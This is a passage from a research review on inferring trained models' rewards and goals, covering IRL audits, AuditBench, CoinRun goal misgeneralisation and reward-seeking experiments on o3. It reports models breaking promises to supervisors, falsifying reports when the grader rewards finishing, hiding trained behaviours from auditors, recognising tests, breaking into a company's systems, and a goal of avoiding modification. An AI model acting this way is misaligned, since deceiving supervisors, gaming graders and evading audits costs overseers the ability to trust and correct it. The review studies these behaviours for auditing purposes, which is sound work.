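### What an accuracy score measures

An earlier attempt shows that a test of reward recovery can easily measure something else. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using rewards from a toxicity classifier. They then tried to recover the reward by fitting a simple scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, so that non-toxic answers from the trained model scored higher than toxic answers from the model before training.

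The recovered rewards sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with an accuracy of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. These figures measure agreement with the sentences' labels, not with the training reward. The recovered rewards sorted the sentences slightly better than the training reward did, so a perfect copy of the training reward would have scored lower.

The method also used information that an auditor might not have. Its training text was already divided into toxic and non-toxic, which indicated what the reward was about. On one standard set of prompts, the larger model's original training reduced the probability of toxic text only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the model's behaviour contained little evidence of the reward. Yet the recovered reward was more accurate for this model than for the smaller one, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from the labels and the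 frozen language model.

The policies did contribute to the recovered rewards, since the smaller model's recovered reward was no better than chance when the original RLHF run had gone badly. Retraining on a good recovered reward also reduced toxicity about as much as the original training had. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after the original training.

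Joselowitz and colleagues saved a recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the rewards saved for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some mainly gave low scores to toxic sentences, and others mainly gave high scores to harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as useful because it offers several interpretations of people's preferences. But part of the variety comes from an added constant, which no policy can reveal. For example, scores of 5 for harmless text and −1 for toxic text differ from scores of 1 and −5 only by a shift of 4.

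*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) responds to this ambiguity with Bayesian IRL, which keeps a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. The distribution shows the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

### Inferring trade-offs between values

A different approach is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known quantities and estimate the weights. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took such a model from psychology, where Yoon and colleagues (2020) had used it to explain polite speech.

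In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five. The language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, made up of four descriptions and their negations. The psychological model gives each option a utility with three parts:

- Informational utility is higher when a listener can infer the true rating from the remark.
- Social utility is higher when the remark leads the listener to expect a better rating.
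- Presentational utility is higher when the remark makes clear what balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project.

The probability of an option rises exponentially with the weighted sum of these utilities. People trying to be both informative and kind often choose indirect remarks such as "not amazing", which protect the listener's feelings and still convey something about the cake.

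Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Versions that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information and less to kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions shift people's weights. On answers not used in the fitting, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. This is a weak test, because a quite different model of the speaker might also beat random weights.

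They also followed eight training runs, covering every combination of two starting models, two sets of human or AI feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback or the training method did.

This result makes sense because Murthy and colleagues fit the utilities to the trained model's whole policy, whereas the log-ratio divides out the reference model's tendencies. If the reference model already tended to give tactful answers, that tendency counts towards the inferred weights even if the later reward did not depend on tact. The weights may therefore describe the trained model well without showing what its trainers rewarded.

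The pretrained model that a reward model is built on can also influence the training reward. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models and found that those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even when developers had used the same preference data and training process. An auditor who recovered such a reward perfectly would still not know which parts came from people's choices and which from the pretrained model. Using a pretrained language model to reconstruct the reward might add similar biases.

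### Finding hidden behaviours

Auditors usually want to know what a model has learned in training, whether or not it learned it from a reward. To test how well auditors can find this out, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. The models learned these behaviours through fine-tuning on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, so there was no reward to recover. Further training made the models less likely to admit to the behaviour.

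An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used ordinary chat alone, and in 58% when it also had the best tool tested. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings, had the model under investigation continue them as plain text outside the chat format, and gave the investigator all the results.

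Access to the target model's internals helped less. Five tools that used this access raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. One tool, which altered the target model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator could fail to use good evidence from a tool, so these figures depend partly on the investigator's skill.

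The investigator worked only with the finished models, not their earlier versions. Comparing the two might make some hidden behaviours easier to find, but the investigator would still need to ask the right questions. Using ordinary chat, it found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in 17. With access to longer conversations from an automated testing system, it found deference in 41 runs and concern for animal welfare in 37.

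A reward reconstructed from samples depends on the prompts in the same way. If a model favours one country only when asked about a particular dispute, and none of the 50,000 prompts mentions that dispute, the two models' answers may not show this. The reconstructed reward could then closely match the training reward on every sampled answer and still miss the part the auditor was looking for.

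## Experiments on whether trained agents pursue their reward

The identifiability theorems assume that a policy is optimal or soft-optimal for the reward it was trained on, but training guarantees neither. An agent can score very well in training by following a rule that matches the reward only in the situations it trained on. Someone who infers a reward from its behaviour may then get one that describes the agent well but that the trainers never used.

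### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on computer-generated levels. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. They got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

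Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places within the agents' reach. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but gets little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports results for an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With the coin in a random place, this agent got it in 59.13% of levels. That is only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent, and a player crossing a level will often hit the coin by accident. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

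An observer who sees only the training levels can't tell whether the reward is for reaching the coin or for reaching the end, because both fit the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare this to what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, in which two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every observed situation but would lead to different behaviour in others.

Watching the agent in levels where the coin has been moved makes the observer more confident in the wrong reward. Suppose an agent that seeks the coin would get it in 95% of these levels, and an agent that runs to the end would get it in 59%. Each coin the agent collects then raises the odds of "reach the coin" by a factor of 1.6, and each coin it misses lowers them by a factor of about 8. After six collected coins and four misses, the evidence favours "reach the end" by about 260 to 1. In the theorems about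 several environments, a second environment narrows the candidates towards the true reward, but here it rules out the true reward because the agent isn't optimal for it in the new levels.

The observer who infers that the agent's goal is to "reach the end" would still predict correctly where it goes, but that goal is a poor guide to the reward function the trainers wrote.

### Which goal the agent learned

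"Reach the end" could mean several things, such as running right or heading for the wall. To tell these two apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time.

The agent's value estimates suggested a different goal. PPO trains a policy together with a critic, a second network output that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference, even though the trainers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin. The policy ran right, so an auditor who examined the critic would reach a different conclusion from one who watched the agent play.

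Agents in other environments pursued other substitutes for the reward. One agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. In another maze, an agent was rewarded for each chest it opened and needed a key for each one. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the proportions were reversed, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have since studied such outcomes across more than 100 training pipelines and more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and identify salient features as one driver.

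More varied training can prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also used inverse reinforcement learning to test whether a policy has a goal. They calculated the probability of the observed path for an agent pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals, and compared it with the path's average probability under many policies chosen without regard to any goal. In a small grid world, the test put the probability of goal-directed behaviour at 99.99% for a policy that went to the goal's old location, and at 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and acted randomly elsewhere. The test shows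 whether a goal explains the behaviour better than an arbitrary rule does, but a large enough table of instructions could still pass it.

### The argument that reward is not the goal

The CoinRun agent learned to pursue something that merely accompanied its reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should usually expect this, and that deep reinforcement learning won't generally produce agents that care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A robot trained to put away trash would be one if it pressed its own reward button and left the trash on the floor.

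The argument starts from what reward does in training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, the network's parameters θ change after each action by

η × G × ∇ log π(a | s),

where η is the step size, G is the reward that followed, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more probable. The reward appears only as a multiplier. It determines how strongly the update reinforces the action, but the network need not represent reward at all. A CoinRun agent gets the same G for the same path whether it ran right to reach the coin or to reach the wall.

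In Turner's view, such updates strengthen whatever parts of the network led to the action. In the robot, these are probably the parts that recognise trash and move the arm. For reward to become the goal, the network would probably already have to choose actions because it predicted reward, so that training could strengthen that motive. Turner asks why an early agent should connect putting trash away with reward any more than with the blue walls of the room.

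Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward, so this selection doesn't show that agents pursue reward. If the rewarded object is the only red one, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, people don't mainly pursue genetic fitness, even though evolution selected for it.

Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, which would press the reward button if doing so gave more reward. But Turner notes that these guarantees depend on thorough exploration, and a real robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. By the time the robot understands the button, it may already care about trash. It could then foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about, and so leave the button alone.

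### Replies to the argument

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, a system that searches through possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward uses reward directly in each decision. Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE, which learn a policy without planning through an explicit model of the world.

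Another difficulty, which Turner accepts, is that some people care strongly about reward and many care about it a little. He guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without the pleasure. He says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals.

Turner also mentions two conditions that could weaken the argument. If an agent trains on many kinds of task, all of them might reinforce thinking about reward, while each task reinforces its own skills only narrowly. And starting from a pretrained language model changes what the network can compute at the start of training, in ways he had not tried to analyse. Both conditions apply to today's reasoning models. The argument is therefore strongest for agents like the one in CoinRun, which had no way of learning that a grader existed.

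### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested language models for reward-seeking. They define this as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They expect training to encourage reward-seeking because aiming for the grader's approval earns reward under almost any reward function. Aiming for approval can also earn more than doing what the developers intended when the grader is flawed.

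Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), one of Højmark's co-authors, gives the example in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* of a boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles for points. The boat hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. Conversely, a model may decide not to cheat on a test because it expects the grader to notice, which is reward-seeking without hacking.

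A model that seeks approval and a model that wants to do the task behave identically as long as the grader rewards the task. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues gave models false beliefs about what the grader and another authority prefer. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the two prefer opposite things. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so that the models had no example to imitate.

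The contrast is needed because a model that learned only that the grader liked a certain coding style might adopt it on the assumption that users liked it too. This happened in preliminary tests with other models. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognise it as a test.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The first tests used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The possible authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. These tests required 36 separately trained copies of each version, which the researchers tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

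On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

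| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference for the early version and a large one for the late one.

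### How strong the evidence is

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues think the training had not fully overcome the original model's existing preference for the grader.

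They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on one choice of coding style. For the other, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. The shorter *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) adds that these results match Redwood's own view of how thoroughly each model had learned to hack.

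Højmark and colleagues examined whether later versions of o3 absorb the documents better, or remember them more often because they reason for longer, and found that neither explanation adequately accounted for the results. The comparisons without the grader are good evidence against a general improvement in learning from documents, which should have affected them too. Because of these comparisons, the coding-style results are better evidence that the change is specific to the grader than the honesty results are, though the honesty results matter more for safety.

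The trend may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. Two days later, Meinke wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The o3 results support this for one training run, but the failed replication is evidence that reinforcement learning of this kind does not generally produce reward-seeking.

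### What a reward-seeking policy reveals

The two copies of late o3 had gone through the same reinforcement learning, with the same rewards, and differed only in the documents they were given afterwards. An observer who inferred a fixed reward from each copy's behaviour would conclude that one was rewarded for breaking promises and the other for keeping them. This difference would come entirely from the copies' beliefs about the grader.

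A small model shows what the experiment measures. Let b be the log odds of some action without the documents. Suppose that believing the grader prefers the action adds g to the log odds, believing the developers prefer it adds d, and believing that either prefers the opposite subtracts the same amount. The log odds in the two copies are then

b + g − d and b − g + d,

and the gap between them is 2(g − d). The model's original inclination b cancels out. From the percentages in the table, g − d is about 0.4 for early o3 and 2.1 for late o3.

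The gap doesn't determine g and d separately. A model that responds strongly to both parties, and slightly more to the grader, can have the same gap as one that responds weakly to the grader and not at all to the developers. g and d each also combine how much a belief matters to the model with how firmly the model holds it. A stronger response to the grader could therefore come from firmer beliefs or from a stronger wish for approval.

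A rule such as "do whatever the grader wants" describes a reward-seeker better than any fixed reward for particular actions does. But an observer can't use that rule to predict what the model will do without knowing what the model believes about the grader. If those beliefs can be anything, the rule fits every policy, much as an unrestricted planner does.

Reward-seeking could help an auditor recover the training reward. If the model has accurate beliefs about its graders, its behaviour on tasks like those in training may reflect what they actually rewarded, including their mistakes. In unfamiliar situations, its behaviour reflects a guess about who is grading and what they want. A reward reconstructed from the model's answers would mix the training reward with these guesses unless the auditor could tell which situations the model treated as similar to training.

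### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In CoinRun, varied training levels helped the agent learn the intended goal, but varied training may have a different effect on a model that can think about graders. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

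A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick, which the model uses in 1% of its early attempts at that kind of task. Suppose the model also has a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, which it uses in 0.01% of its early attempts at any task. If both always earn the reward, and either becomes dominant after ten rewarded uses, a trick needs about 1,000 attempts at its own kind of task, while the general strategy needs about 100,000 attempts at tasks of any kind.

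With 10 kinds of task, the tricks take over after about 10,000 attempts in total, when the model has used the general strategy about once. With 1,000 kinds of task, the general strategy takes over after 100,000 attempts, when the model has used each trick about once. The crossover is at 100 kinds of task, which is the ratio of each trick's starting probability (1%) to the general strategy's (0.01%). If the general strategy were ten times rarer at the start, the crossover would require ten times as many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a more detailed toy model. Enough variety can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when variety and starting probability are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

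The calculation treats working out what the grader will reward like any other widely useful strategy. Reading instructions carefully, checking one's answers, and trying to do what the user intended would all benefit in the same way. Reward-seeking has an advantage over these only if the model uses it more often at the start or if it earns more reward, for example because some graders reward answers that users wouldn't want.

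*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* presents a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework could be correct even if varied training did not favour reward-seeking, because that prediction also depends on how often models initially use each strategy, how much reward the strategy earns and how well it carries over between tasks.

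The o3 results are compatible with the prediction but don't test it directly, because the versions differed in how long they had trained. A direct test would keep the number of attempts fixed, vary the number of task types, and measure each model's response to beliefs about its grader.

### Situations where the candidate goals disagree

To tell candidate goals apart, an experimenter needs a situation in which they call for different actions. Moving the coin separated "reach the coin" from "reach the end", and the open wall separated "run right" from "touch the wall". For language models, much depends on what the model believes about the situation. The table compares three possible goals:

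| What the model believes | Help the user | Get the grader's approval | Avoid being modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader and the user want the same thing | Do it | Do it | Do it |
| They disagree, and a bad score leads to retraining | Follow the user | Follow the grader | Follow the grader |
| They disagree, but the score has no consequences | Follow the user | Follow the grader | No reason to follow the grader |

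Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both of the last two goals. Their experiments can distinguish these goals from helping the user, but not from each other. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking, so a full table of tests would need more rows and columns.

Behaviour outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Meinke points to an incident in which models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Training had surely never rewarded this particular action, and Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high reward. But a model trying to finish its task by any means might have done the same. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a case in which finishing the task was known to bring no reward.

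A model can invalidate such a test by recognising it as one. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice, so its behaviour looked like that of a model that wanted to help the user. Instilling beliefs through documents makes this less likely, because the prompt doesn't draw attention to the conflict.

Evidence from inside the network can help when behaviour is ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic researchers altered Claude Fable 5's internal activity to counteract its representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model had therefore been using the representation to earn reward, whereas an agent that only runs right would have no such representation.
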